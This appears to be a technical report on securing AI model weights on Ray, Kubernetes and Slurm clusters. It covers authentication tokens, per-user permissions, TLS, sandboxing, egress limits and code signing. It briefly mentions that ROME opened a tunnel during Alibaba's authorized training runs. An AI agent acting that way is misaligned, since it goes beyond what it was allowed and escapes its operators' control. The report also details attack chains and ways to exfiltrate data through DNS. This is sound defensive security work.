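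Anyone who obtains the MUNGE key can sign a message as any user, including root. In February 2026, MUNGE's developers disclosed a flaw that could expose the key. Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, told Slurm sites to treat the flaw like one that gives a local user root access. Slurm's newer built-in authentication was unaffected, but he advised against switching to it as an emergency fix because a site can't safely change authentication systems while jobs are running.

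Slurm's MUNGE key resembles Ray's token, but users never receive it, so a user's stolen laptop shouldn't contain it. Each Slurm user also has a separate identity, so an administrator can close one person's account without changing the key.

An attacker who takes over the Slurm controller can make the daemons run programs under other users' accounts, and so can read those users' weights. The controller's machine also has a copy of the key, which in practice makes the attacker root on most of the cluster. In this respect Slurm's control plane is more powerful than that of a Ray cluster running as an ordinary user.

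### Traffic that nobody checks

Orchestrators control how a job starts, but often not the connections between its parts once it is running. A PyTorch training run on several machines opens its own connections so its processes can find one another and exchange data. PyTorch's security policy warns that these networking features are for internal communication only. They do not check authorization, send messages unencrypted, and accept connections from anywhere. One of them, a remote procedure call system, is designed to run functions that another machine requests.

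This traffic can include the model's weights. In fully sharded training, each worker collects the other workers' slices of the weights as it needs them, so someone who can read the traffic may be able to assemble the full set without opening a file.

A PyTorch program has this weakness whether it runs under Ray, Kubernetes or Slurm. Unix file permissions don't apply to network ports, so Bob's Slurm job may be able to connect to Alice's training run even though it can't read her files. On Kubernetes, any pod can connect to any other by default, even in another namespace. KubeRay 1.7, released in August 2026, can create rules that block outside connections and encrypt traffic between a Ray cluster's pods. According to Anyscale, both features are at an early stage and off by default, and the blocking rules never apply between pods of the same Ray cluster.

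Running one orchestrator inside another can also let users bypass the outer one's access checks. Suppose Alice starts Ray inside her Slurm job without token authentication, and Bob can reach its dashboard port. Bob can submit a job that runs under Alice's Unix account with access to all her files. Slurm doesn't check Bob's job because he submits it directly to Ray. Similarly, a job submitted to Ray on Kubernetes can use the service account of the pod where it runs, even if Kubernetes would not have let the submitter use that account.

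### Earlier attacks on open schedulers

Attackers were exploiting schedulers that required no login years before ShadowRay. Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, has a scheduler called YARN. In its default configuration, YARN accepted jobs over the web from anyone who could reach port 8088. An attacker could request an application number, then submit an application under that number with a shell command to run. By 2018, attackers were using this method to install cryptocurrency miners and build botnets. Hadoop offered a proper login system, but administrators had to turn it on.

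Kubeflow is a set of machine learning tools for Kubernetes. By default, its dashboard was reachable only from inside the cluster, and users were supposed to connect through a secure tunnel. Some found this inconvenient and opened the dashboard to the internet. Microsoft reported in June 2020 that attackers had used such dashboards to run miners on tens of clusters. Kubernetes still enforced its permissions, but the attackers didn't need a Kubernetes account because Kubeflow created the pods for them.

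Similar attacks have since spread beyond schedulers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models. These attackers also collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

### Ray compared with Kubernetes and Slurm

| | Ray | Kubernetes | Slurm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit work? | Anyone who can connect or, with token login on, anyone with the shared token | People and programs with permission to create pods or other workloads in a namespace | People with an account on the cluster |
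| Which account does it run under? | Usually the account that started Ray, for every job | Any service account in the namespace, as the submitter chooses | The submitter's own Unix account |
| What can the daemon on each machine do? | Start programs under Ray's own account, which is root on some clusters | Start containers as root, with limited rights over the rest of the cluster | Start programs as root or as any user |
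| What falls with the control plane? | Every job and its data, but root on the machines only if Ray has it | Every pod, Secret and machine | Every user's jobs and files, and in practice root on the machines |

As the first two rows show, Kubernetes and Slurm identify each submitter and can refuse some of them, while Ray accepts everyone by default. Ray on Kubernetes can now use Kubernetes' permissions to control who logs in, but a job that gets in still runs with the Ray cluster's own access. The anonymous submissions in the ShadowRay campaigns would have failed on a normally configured Slurm cluster, and on Kubernetes unless an add-on forwarded them.

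In the last two rows, Ray's powers are similar to or weaker than those of the other two systems. All three run a daemon on each machine that carries out the control plane's instructions, so whoever can issue those instructions can start a program on a machine that holds the model weights. Replacing Ray with Kubernetes or Slurm would reduce the number of people who can do this, but the new control plane would have at least as much power over the machines.

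## What do tokens and per-user permissions in Ray fix?

Ray's token login stops anyone without the token from running code on a cluster, which closes the route that attackers used in both ShadowRay campaigns. On Kubernetes, Ray can also identify each caller and refuse those who have no permission for that cluster. Both checks happen before a job starts, and a job that Ray accepts has as much access as it would have had without them.

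### How the token works

Where token login is optional, the operator turns it on by setting the environment variable `RAY_AUTH_MODE` to `token` on every machine. Ray's guide for users and Ray's notes for its own developers describe what happens on a cluster that an engineer sets up by hand:

1. The engineer runs `ray get-auth-token --generate`, which writes a token to the file `~/.ray/auth_token` in the home directory. If the file already holds a token, the command keeps it.
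2. The engineer copies the file to every machine in the cluster and to any other computer that will submit jobs.
3. When Ray starts, it looks for the token in the environment variable `RAY_AUTH_TOKEN`, then in a file that the operator has named, then in the default file. If the named file is missing or empty, Ray stops instead of trying the next place.
4. When someone submits a job, the client adds a header to the request with the word `Bearer` and the token.
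5. The job server compares this token with the one the cluster started with. It answers a missing token with error 401 and a wrong one with error 403.
6. The head node and the workers attach the same token to the messages they send each other, and the receiving side checks it too.

People who open the dashboard in a browser paste the token into a form. Ray then stores the token in a browser cookie that lasts up to 30 days.

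*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) lists the services that check the token, including the dashboard, the Global Control Service, the raylets and the agents, which are helper programs on each machine. Most of these communicate through gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs, and new gRPC services written in C++ get the check automatically from shared code. But Ray's developers have to add it by hand to each new web service. If they forget, the service will accept requests from anyone, even on a cluster with token authentication turned on.

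Local connections to the object store skip the token check, so an intruder on the machine can connect to it without one. In version 2.61, operators will also be able to exempt the pages that publish usage statistics, so that monitoring tools can read them without a token.

KubeRay can set up token authentication itself. According to Ray's guide to tokens on Kubernetes, the operator passes the token from its Secret to every Ray container as an environment variable. This is slightly odd, because Ray's general guide recommends using a file so that other code can't read the token from the environment. Anyone who can read the Secret also has the token, and on Kubernetes that usually includes anyone who can create pods in the namespace.

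### Why a web page can't get past it

A token stops the DNS rebinding attack (CVE-2025-62593) because the request must include a secret that the malicious page doesn't have. Ray's old header check didn't require a secret.

The page can't read the token file, because browsers don't let web pages open files on the disk. Guessing the token won't work either, since one made with Ray's instructions for older versions of KubeRay comes from 32 random bytes and could have any of 2²⁵⁶ values.

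The login cookie doesn't give the attacker a way around this. Browsers attach cookies to requests automatically, but only when the request goes to the site name the cookie is stored under. A developer who logged in to the dashboard at `localhost` has a cookie for `localhost`, while the malicious page sends its requests to the attacker's domain name. DNS rebinding changes the address behind that name but not the name itself, so the browser leaves the cookie out and Ray rejects the job. Ray also marks the cookie so that scripts can't read it and other sites can't trigger requests that carry it.

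The token also protects against requests that don't come from a browser. PCPJack spreads by submitting jobs from infected machines on the same network. A cluster that requires the token would reject those jobs unless the infected machine had a copy of it, as an engineer's workstation might well have.

### When the login becomes the default

| Ray version | Release | Token login |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | November 2025 | Available, off by default |
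| 2.55.0 | April 2026 | Off by default, can use Kubernetes permissions |
| 2.59.0 | 2 October 2026 | On by default for local clusters |
| 2.60.1 | Newest version in late November 2026 | On by default for local clusters |
| 2.61 | Not yet released in late November 2026 | On by default for every cluster |

(The exact date of 2.52.0 is uncertain. The release list for *Ray* on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, gives 21 November, which is also the date of Saglam's launch post. Anyscale later gave 26 November, the day it published the browser flaw.)

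A local cluster runs on a single machine, such as a developer's laptop. From Ray 2.59, a script that starts one with `ray.init()` creates a token if none exists and turns the login on. This protects the machines most at risk from malicious web pages. The command `ray start --head`, which can also start the head node of a larger cluster, turns the login on only if it finds a token. Otherwise it logs a warning and starts with the login off. A newly rented machine probably has no token, and an operator who starts Ray from a script may never see the warning.

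Version 2.61 will close this gap. According to Ray's documentation for that version, `ray start --head` will not start without a token, and `ray up`, which launches a cluster on rented machines, will create a token and send it to the head node, which passes it to the workers. But at the end of November 2026, PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still listed 2.60.1 as the newest release, so large clusters like those in the ShadowRay campaigns could still start with no login.

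Operators will be able to turn off the login in Ray 2.61 by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on every machine and client. The head node will then log a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. If one machine has the login on and another has it off, the connection fails, so a mismatch can't remove the protection. Some operators will probably turn the login off anyway when an upgrade breaks their scripts. Those who turn it off and use a proxy with its own login may have trouble, because the dashboard will reject any request that carries an `Authorization` header. They will have to make the proxy remove the header or turn on Ray's login.

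The new defaults will take time to reach users. According to Pepy, which counts downloads of Python packages, versions 2.53 to 2.58 of *Ray*, which all have the login off by default, made up just over half of downloads in a three-month period ending in the fall of 2026. Most of that period came before 2.59, so the figures don't measure how quickly people adopted it, and they include repeated downloads by automated test systems. But version 2.54.0, from February, still accounted for about 6% of downloads. If people are as slow to move to 2.61, many clusters will start without a login well into 2027.

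### A launch post and a rejected CVE

Token authentication was off by default when it shipped, although Saglam wrote in his launch post that it would "ship as an opt-out", meaning on unless the user turned it off. He probably meant "opt-in", because in the next sentence he promised that it would become the default in future releases. But he also wrote that every Ray server component "now enforces authentication", so a reader could easily have upgraded to 2.52.0 and assumed the cluster was protected.

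On 26 November 2025 the security company VulnCheck registered Ray's default of leaving token authentication off as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck warned that an attacker who could reach a cluster with default settings could still submit jobs and run any code. *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, its advisory, credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and rates the severity 9.3 out of 10.

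The entry lasted less than a week. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck rejected it on 2 December at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE program. According to the notice, it was rejected because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The CVE is still marked as rejected.

The conflict with the older CVE is a fair reason, because a cluster with no login is exposed to the same attack as one with its login switched off. The appeal to the vendor's security model is weaker, because it relies on Anyscale's own view that the network should block outsiders, which is the point in dispute. The original CVE is still listed as "disputed" despite the same objection, and Anyscale started changing the default ten months later.

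The rejected entry still affects some users. GitHub's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) rates the problem as critical in all versions up to 2.52.0, and a copy of the advisory was still in Google's vulnerability database in February 2026. A scanner that relies on that copy would flag 2.52.0 but not 2.52.1, which came out a week later with token authentication still off by default. An engineer could clear the warning by upgrading to 2.52.1 without making the cluster any safer.

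### What the shared token leaves open

The token is a shared password that never expires, so anyone who steals it has full control of the cluster until the operator replaces it. Ray's maintainers advise each user to make the token file readable only by that user's account. This protects the token from other accounts on the machine, but not from a malicious program the user runs.

Separate clusters may also share a token unintentionally. In 2.61, `ray up` will send the engineer's existing token to each new cluster, and under the current instructions, engineers copy the same default file. An engineer who launches three clusters from one laptop therefore gives all three the same token unless they set up different ones.

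To keep eavesdroppers from copying the token, Ray's maintainers suggest an SSH tunnel, a private network that encrypts all traffic, or a proxy that accepts connections encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. A proxy in front of the cluster protects the token on its way from the engineer's laptop, but not in the messages between the head node and the workers, which carry the same token.

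The token also doesn't block access that bypasses Ray. For example, an attacker with an SSH key for the head node can log in and read the token from the disk.

### Individual permissions on Kubernetes

Since Ray 2.55 and KubeRay 1.6, operators on Kubernetes can replace the shared token with individual identities. Suppose Alice wants to submit a job to a Ray cluster called `vision`. Ray's guide to Kubernetes permissions sets out the process:

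1. Alice gets a token that belongs to her alone, for example from a Kubernetes service account. On Google's cloud she can use her normal Google login.
2. She submits the job with this token in the request.
3. Ray sends the token to Kubernetes, which confirms that it is valid and that it belongs to Alice.
4. Ray asks Kubernetes whether Alice has a permission called `ray:write` on `vision`.
5. If she does, Ray accepts the job and remembers that her token is valid for up to five minutes.

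An administrator grants the permission with a role that names `vision` and a binding that gives Alice the role. To remove her access, the administrator deletes the binding. Ray may accept her requests for another five minutes, but nobody has to restart the cluster or give her colleagues new tokens. Jobs she has already started can keep running because their processes use the cluster's own account.

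According to Anyscale, Ray checks for the same permission, `ray:write`, on every request, so an administrator can't let an auditor read logs without also letting the auditor run code. KubeRay 1.6 did not support per-user permissions for clusters it creates automatically for one job or service.

Ray's example configuration also lets a job on one cluster use other clusters in the same namespace. The cluster's pods need an identity to communicate with each other, so KubeRay puts a service account token inside every Ray container, where any job can read it. The example gives that account `ray:write` through a role that, in Anyscale's published version, doesn't name a particular cluster, so the token works on every Ray cluster in the namespace. A malicious job on `vision` could submit a job to a second cluster there, even though Alice has no permission on that cluster. Operators can prevent this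 by naming the cluster in the role or by giving each cluster its own namespace.

KubeRay's History Server, which shows logs from past and current clusters, does not fully support individual identities yet. To display a live cluster, it reads the shared token from the cluster's Secret and adds it to each viewer's request. Viewers don't need the token themselves, so the operator has to control who can open the server. The server's account can also read the tokens of many clusters, which makes it a useful target for attackers.

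### Certificates between nodes

A token proves that the sender knows a secret, but it doesn't encrypt the message or prove that the receiver is genuine. Mutual TLS does both. Each machine has a private key and a certificate signed by an authority that all the machines trust. When two machines connect, they check each other's certificates and agree on a key to encrypt the traffic. This prevents eavesdroppers from reading the token and machines without a valid certificate from joining.

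Operators could already set up TLS by hand. Ray's *TLS Authentication* provides scripts that make a separate key and certificate for each pod. The example configuration stores the signing authority's private key in a Kubernetes Secret. Ray's maintainers warn against this in production because anyone who read the key could create certificates that the whole cluster would trust. KubeRay 1.7 automates this setup with cert-manager, a separate tool that issues certificates. Anyscale labels the feature alpha, and administrators have to switch it on.

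Ray's maintainers found that encryption slows small workloads a lot and large ones relatively less, so large training runs might lose little speed. The maintainers give no figures.

Mutual TLS covers only Ray's gRPC connections. The Jobs API uses HTTP, so an engineer who submits jobs over an untrusted network still needs a tunnel or an encrypting proxy. Mutual TLS also doesn't cover the connections that PyTorch opens during training, which may carry the weights. Each certificate identifies a pod rather than a person, so a malicious job that can read the pod's private key can impersonate the pod.

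### One stolen credential

A hypothetical laboratory has 40 researchers, eight on each of five projects, and each project is training its own model. A thief gets into one researcher's laptop and copies the credential for Ray. The thief can also connect to the laboratory's network.

| Arrangement | What the thief needs | Projects within reach | How the laboratory ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
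| Shared cluster, no login | Only the network connection | All five | Blocks the thief's route into the network |
| Shared cluster, one token | Any of the 40 researchers' copies | All five | Restarts the cluster and gives 40 people a new token |
| Five clusters, one token each | A copy from one of a project's eight researchers | One | Restarts one cluster and gives eight people a new token |
| Five clusters, individual permissions | The Kubernetes credential of one of a project's eight researchers | One | Deletes one binding, with a delay of up to five minutes |

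Suppose each researcher has a 1% chance of losing a credential in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, so each project on the shared cluster with one token has a 33% chance of exposure. With separate clusters, each project can be reached with only eight people's credentials, so its chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The laboratory still has a 33% chance of losing at least one credential, but the average number of projects exposed in a year falls from about 1.7 to 0.4.

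Most of this improvement comes from separating the clusters. If the laboratory gave everyone individual permissions but kept one shared cluster, the thief could still reach all five projects, because Ray doesn't isolate jobs from each other. Individual permissions mainly help after the theft, when the administrator can remove one person without disturbing the rest and can more easily see whose credential the thief used. In both cases, ending the thief's access to Ray does not remove a reverse shell or delete the thief's copy of a checkpoint.

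The table also assumes that each cluster can read only its own project's checkpoints. If all five clusters share a cloud account that can read every storage bucket, a thief who gets into one cluster can download all five models. The separation would also fail if the clusters shared a token, or if the thief stole the credential of an engineer who manages all five.

### What an authorized job can still do

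An authorized job can still run any code. The token and the Kubernetes check verify that a user may submit a job, but they don't inspect its code, and Ray's maintainers expect operators to admit only trusted code. These checks would not stop a malicious package in a researcher's own job. They also would not have stopped ROME from opening its tunnel, because Alibaba's team had authorized the training runs.

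## How can jobs and orchestrators be given fewer powers?

A training job has to read one starting checkpoint, write new checkpoints to one place and exchange data with its own machines. It can usually do much more, because it inherits the permissions of the cluster it runs on. Operators can remove most of these extra powers without changing the training code. The weights are still in plaintext on machines the orchestrator controls, so an attacker who gets code into the right job can read them. But fewer jobs have access to any given model, and the attacker has fewer ways to send the weights out or keep access after the job ends.

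### A cluster for each job

Ray does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from one another, so the simplest remedy is to give each job its own cluster. On Kubernetes, an engineer can submit a RayJob object, and KubeRay then creates a Ray cluster for that job and deletes it when the job ends. The cluster contains no other team's actors or objects for a malicious job to call or fetch. Any reverse shell in the cluster's containers closes when KubeRay deletes them.

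Starting a new cluster for each run makes researchers wait while Kubernetes finds machines, starts the pods and often downloads a large container image. The wait hardly matters for a week of training, but it is irritating for a two-minute test. Anyscale gives no start-up times. A team that finds the wait too long can keep one cluster per project, which at least separates the projects.

Separate Ray clusters are not completely isolated from each other. Pods from two clusters may run on the same physical machine, separated only by their containers. KubeRay also lets users choose what to delete after a job, and deleting only the worker pods leaves any intruder on the head node in place. Since version 1.7, operators can keep the Global Control Service's database for a new cluster to recover from. If an attacker had altered the records, the new cluster could inherit the changes.

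Operators who use RayJobs also have to do without individual logins, which Ray's reference for KubeRay lists as unsupported for RayJobs. The trade is probably worth it because, with token login on, KubeRay can generate a separate token for each cluster. A stolen token then gives access to only one job and stops working once that cluster is gone. Operators lose this benefit if they supply the same token for every cluster.

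### An identity that can read one checkpoint

A separate Ray cluster does little to protect the models in storage if its workload identity can read all of them. The administrator can instead create an account for one job that can only read one folder, such as `base-models/v3`, and add files to another, such as `runs/4127`. The cloud provider gives the job temporary keys for that account, which might last an hour. The job then cannot download the company's other models, whereas it could with the broad role that Ray's launcher gives machines on Amazon's cloud by default.

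Short-lived keys help most against a thief who copies a key and uses it elsewhere. They do less against an intruder inside the job, because a job that runs for three weeks must keep renewing its keys, and the intruder can use each new one. The administrator could withdraw access to the starting model once the job has loaded it, but the job may need the model again after a crash, and it needs to read its own checkpoints to resume.

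Two shortcuts can defeat a narrow identity:

- The pod may still be able to request keys for the machine's own, broader role. Lumelsky and Elbaz found compromised machines with access to roles in Amazon's Kubernetes service. The operator has to block that route or strip the machine's role as well.
- A narrow account gives little protection if a broad one sits in the same Kubernetes namespace, because the submitter can choose between them.

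Google's internal orchestrator, Borg, closes the second shortcut by letting only the employees responsible for a service start jobs under that service's identity. A Kubernetes administrator can get a similar result by putting sensitive accounts in their own namespaces.

Storage keys kept in Kubernetes Secrets need separate protection from people who can create pods. *KubeKeeper* encrypts Secrets and decrypts them only for pods an administrator has explicitly authorized. In tests by Rostamipoor and colleagues, it protected Secrets against every excessive permission they had identified, without significantly slowing pod creation.

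With narrower permissions, researchers can no longer open any checkpoint whenever they want. Someone comparing forty models needs permission for forty folders, and if each request takes a day, the team will soon ask for a single account that can read everything. A program that creates the permissions from the job's description would avoid much of this pressure.

### No root and no access to the host

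A job that runs as root or mounts the machine's files may be able to reach other jobs' weights on that machine. The operator can make jobs run as an ordinary user, forbid privileged containers and the mounting of host folders, and remove capabilities the jobs don't need. Training programs need few capabilities, though fast networking between machines often requires the capability to lock memory.

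*KubeCap* found that 74.67% of the Kubernetes projects it studied left capabilities at their defaults. Its tool, also called KubeCap, identifies which system calls a program can reach and which capabilities those calls need. On ten projects, the tool removed 54.97% of capabilities on average.

Kubernetes' role-based permissions can't impose these limits by themselves, because they can let a user create pods but can't control the fields inside a pod's description, such as the one that makes it privileged. Administrators need a further check on each request. In *KubeFence*, Cesarano and Natella (2025) built one that identifies the fields an application uses from its published configuration and rejects requests that use any others. It blocked all the attacks they tried and reduced the attack surface by 35% on average compared with role-based permissions alone. It added about 50 milliseconds,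 or 21%, to management operations and didn't slow running containers.

One argument for filtering access to Kubernetes features is that most users never use the ones that attackers exploit. Researchers traced 49 past Kubernetes vulnerabilities to the affected code and ran 6,580 of the project's own tests. Only 29 of those tests used any of that code. Filtering suits an application that people install from a fixed template. Research jobs vary more, so a filter for them would probably have to be looser.

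Without root, researchers can't install system software during a run and may lose some debugging tools. They have to put what they need into the container image beforehand.

Containers also share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can still let a job escape its container. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes using gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel, for some higher-risk tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* reports that an OpenAI engineer argued in July 2026 that microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels, were clearly better than containers or gVisor for running untrusted code. The following month, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said that workloads running untrusted or model-written code must use stronger sandboxes.

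### Machines that never hold weights

Many jobs, such as preparing data or testing programs written by a model, don't need the model's weights. A test machine, for example, only has to receive the program and return the result. If these jobs run on separate machines from those that hold the weights, an attacker who escapes a job's container won't find a model in memory or on disk.

Kubernetes administrators can reserve a group of machines with a marker called a taint, which keeps out any pod without a matching "toleration". But the submitter writes the toleration into the pod's description, so an attacker can add it too, and the administrator needs another rule to control who may use it. Inside one Ray cluster, labels on machines give no protection, since any job can ask to run on a particular machine.

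*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this separation much further. The draft is for laboratories that want to withstand the most capable state attackers. It puts every system that reads the most sensitive weights into a "Weight Enclave", a physically separate network within a larger one that has no connection to the outside world. Training, fine-tuning, answering queries and research on a model's internals all happen in the enclave.

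Splitting machines into separate groups costs money because idle accelerators in one group can't run jobs queued in the other. The separation fails if both groups share a control plane, since whoever takes over the API server can start a pod in either group. It also fails if an add-on with broad permissions runs on every machine. For the most valuable models, it therefore makes sense to run a second control plane with as few add-ons as possible.

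### Where a job can send data

An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out of the cluster. Red Hat's *Guide to Kubernetes egress network policies* explains that a Kubernetes pod without outbound rules can send data anywhere. It is safer to block all outbound traffic except to listed destinations, as OpenAI says it does for research workloads.

KubeRay 1.7 can create rules that block a Ray cluster's incoming connections, outgoing connections or both. The rules allow traffic within the cluster because Ray needs it to exchange tasks and data. They can therefore stop an intruder from leaving the cluster but not from spreading within it, which is another reason to keep clusters small.

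The network rules work only if a network plugin enforces them, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. A pod may also start before its rules take effect, leaving it briefly unrestricted, so Ray's maintainers advise operators to block traffic for the whole namespace first. People can also forget to turn the rules on. Red Hat avoids this in OpenShift AI 3.0 by applying network isolation and encrypted internal connections to every Ray cluster.

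Broad exceptions are probably the most common weakness in these rules. Ray's guide to them includes an example that lets workers download packages by allowing connections to any address on port 443, the normal port for secure websites. The 2025 attackers used that port to download scripts from GitLab and GitHub, connect to their mining pool, and run at least one reverse shell. The example rule would have allowed all of these connections. An internal copy of approved packages is safer, although researchers then have to wait for someone to add new ones.

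Workers also need DNS to find the head node, and an attacker can send data out by hiding it in the names a program looks up. A name can have up to 253 characters, enough for about 140 bytes of data once encoded. Sending a 140 GB model this way would take a billion lookups, or more than 11 days at 1,000 a second, but a single lookup is enough to send a password. Operators can prevent this with a DNS server that answers only for approved names.

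Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of a model even when an attacker finds a permitted destination. The limit equals the model's size in bits divided by the time a theft should take. For a 1 TB model to take a year to copy, all outgoing traffic must stay below about 254 kilobits per second, or roughly 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. For a 140 GB model, the limit is 35 kilobits per second. Smaller models are therefore harder to protect this way, and a busy public service would exceed either limit.

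Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who controls the software can't lift it. They suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, but have not yet chosen a figure for the limit. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary in a 2025 report on its security measures. Setting them had already helped the company by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

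### Which code may start

Operators can also restrict which jobs run. An admission rule checks a job before the orchestrator starts it, and can require a signed container image or code that a second person has reviewed. The best-documented example is Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which Google developed to reduce the risk from its own employees and from attackers using their accounts. Borg starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

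Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the process:

1. An engineer changes the code, and at least one other engineer approves the change.
2. A locked-down build system produces the program and signs a record of its source code, dependencies and build settings.
3. Someone submits the program as a job under a particular service's identity. Borg's central controller has BAB check the job against that service's policy.
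4. If the job passes, the controller gives it a certificate that proves its identity to other services. Otherwise the job doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it has permission to start jobs.
5. At least once a day, BAB checks running jobs against the latest policies and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply.

The fourth step is the most useful for protecting weights because it ties an identity to reviewed code. An engineer who is allowed to run the training service still can't use its storage access with an unreviewed program. By default, the review also covers command-line arguments and other settings. The daily check is weaker because it only sends an alert.

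Google's BAB, the leading precedent for reviewing code before it runs, allows exceptions. In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason, and BAB records the code and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies or none. Google also exempts some work that doesn't suit human review before deployment. Its first example is the iterative development of machine learning code, which is the kind of work Ray users do most. Google uses "alternative controls" for this work but doesn't describe them.

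Google first recruited service owners who wanted BAB's protection, and later made it mandatory. Lees and Chuvakin write that the policies at first only reported violations, which avoided disruption but left the operations team repairing preventable problems. New projects now usually get enforcement almost from the start. Adoption was easier at Google because most teams already shared one code repository and one build system, and were used to code review. A laboratory whose researchers work in notebooks on rented machines would have to change much more. Neither account gives the number of jobs BAB has blocked or the amount of engineers' time it takes.

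### What a signed image leaves out

A signature on a container image proves that nobody has changed the image since an approved system built it. A normal Ray image contains Python, a shell and Ray itself, all of which can run new instructions. Suppose Kubernetes accepts only signed images and a team starts a Ray cluster from one. An attacker then submits a job to port 8265 with a command that downloads and runs a script. Kubernetes checked the pod when it started but does not check the Ray job, so the attacker's script runs inside an image that still matches its signature.

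To make the signature worth more, the operator has to control everything that can become code:

- Reviewers approve the entrypoint, its arguments and the working directory along with the image.
- The build system installs all packages beforehand, and the job can't install more.
- Nobody can submit further jobs or open an interactive session once the cluster is running.
- The job loads checkpoints and datasets only in formats that can't contain instructions.

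Even when images are signed, Ray's machines send one another functions as pickled bytes, which the signatures don't cover. A reviewer can also miss a malicious line of code. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming in their enclaves and require signatures even on the small programs that run on the accelerators. They also warn that an attacker might leak data through a sequence of approved operations, and list this as an unsolved problem for ordinary research workloads.

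### Fewer powers for the orchestrator

Restrictions on jobs don't help much if an attacker can use the orchestrator's own permissions to remove them. Administrators can start by removing permissions that the software never uses. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that 108 Kubernetes applications use with those they are granted. It found exploitable excess permissions in 50 of the applications, and 94.6% of its tool's reports were correct. The attacker in the study needs to control only one pod, which is easier than taking over a whole machine.

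Removing these permissions shouldn't disrupt researchers' work unless the tool has missed a rare use of one of them. The permissions an operator needs are harder to reduce, but an administrator can run a separate KubeRay operator for the namespace that holds the weights, so that a token stolen from another team's operator doesn't work there. Each extra operator also needs to be kept up to date.

An autoscaler needs permission to create machines only if the cluster changes size during a run. Many large training runs use a fixed number of machines, so the operator can create them at the start and turn the autoscaler off. The head node then no longer needs the network exception that lets the autoscaler reach the Kubernetes API server. A fixed cluster leaves machines idle when demand falls and makes jobs queue when it rises. If the cluster does need to grow, the administrator can restrict the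 autoscaler to one type of machine, one role with few permissions and a maximum number of machines.

Somebody must still be able to change roles, network rules and admission policies. Requiring a second person's approval for these changes means that one stolen account is not enough to make them. Anthropic employees who need access to model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also requires signed changes and, in some cases, additional reviews for code repositories that contain its security infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues suggest dividing a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can act alone even by tampering with the approval system.

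Two-person approval slows down urgent repairs, so most organizations will want an emergency override, which an attacker may try to use. Busy colleagues may also approve requests without reading them. The rule also doesn't cover software such as operators and autoscalers, which change the cluster all day using their own tokens. An attacker who steals one of those tokens doesn't need approval.

### One fine-tuning job, before and after

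A hypothetical job fine-tunes a 140 GB model on two machines with eight accelerators each. It first runs on a large Ray cluster that requires no login and gives jobs root privileges and a broad cloud role, like some of the clusters the attackers found in 2025. The team then applies the restrictions described above.

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submit code | Anyone who can reach port 8265 | An internal service that starts reviewed jobs |
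| Choose what runs | Any command or package | One reviewed entrypoint in a signed image |
| Use machines | The whole shared cluster | Two machines, until the job ends |
| Read from storage | Every model in the cloud account | The starting model and the job's own checkpoints |
| Write to storage | Any folder, including other teams' checkpoints | New files in one output folder |
| Act on the machine | Root, with access to host files | Ordinary user, with no host files |
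| Change the cluster or cloud account | Create machines and assign roles | Nothing |
| Connect to the outside | Any address | Approved storage, logs and DNS names |
| Connect to its own Ray cluster | All ports | All ports |

The 2025 campaign would have failed at its first step, because the attackers could not have submitted a test job. The other restrictions matter if an attacker gets in by another route, such as a malicious package that the reviewers missed. For that case, the next table follows the stages that Lumelsky and Elbaz documented. The "after" column is deduced from the rules, and a test might find mistakes in them.

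| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that the code has run | Works | Fails, if DNS answers only for approved names |
| Run on every machine in the cluster | More than a thousand machines in one case | Works, on two machines |
| Download more scripts | Works | Fails |
| Open a reverse shell | Works | Fails |
| Install services and a root SSH key | Works | Fails, and other changes disappear with the container |
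| Disguise a program as a system process | Works | Works inside the container |
| Mine cryptocurrency for a pool | Works | The miner can use the accelerators but can't reach its pool |
| Collect passwords and cloud keys | Everything in job settings and the machine's role | The job's own temporary key |
| Read model weights | Every model the account can open | The starting model and the new checkpoints |
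| Attack other Ray clusters | Works | Fails |

The attacker can still read a complete model, but the restrictions protect the company's other models and make this one harder to send out. The attacker can also still alter the model during training, and a later job could load the damaged result.

The operator has to restrict the storage connection in the first table to the company's own buckets. Many companies can rent space from the same storage service, so a rule that allows connections to the service's addresses may also let the attacker upload the weights to a bucket of their own. OpenAI uses private network links where it can, which keeps the list of permitted internet routes short, but a private link to a storage service still needs this restriction.

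### Fast experiments and a strict tier

Researchers can reasonably object to these restrictions because they often learn by changing a few lines, running the result and changing it again, and they can't predict which packages or checkpoints they will want next. If a team starts 200 runs a day and each needs ten minutes of review, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, which is more than four people's full-time work. A laboratory under competitive pressure would probably drop the review requirement or approve everything. Google's exemption for machine learning code suggests that the problem is real even at a company that is very good at code review.

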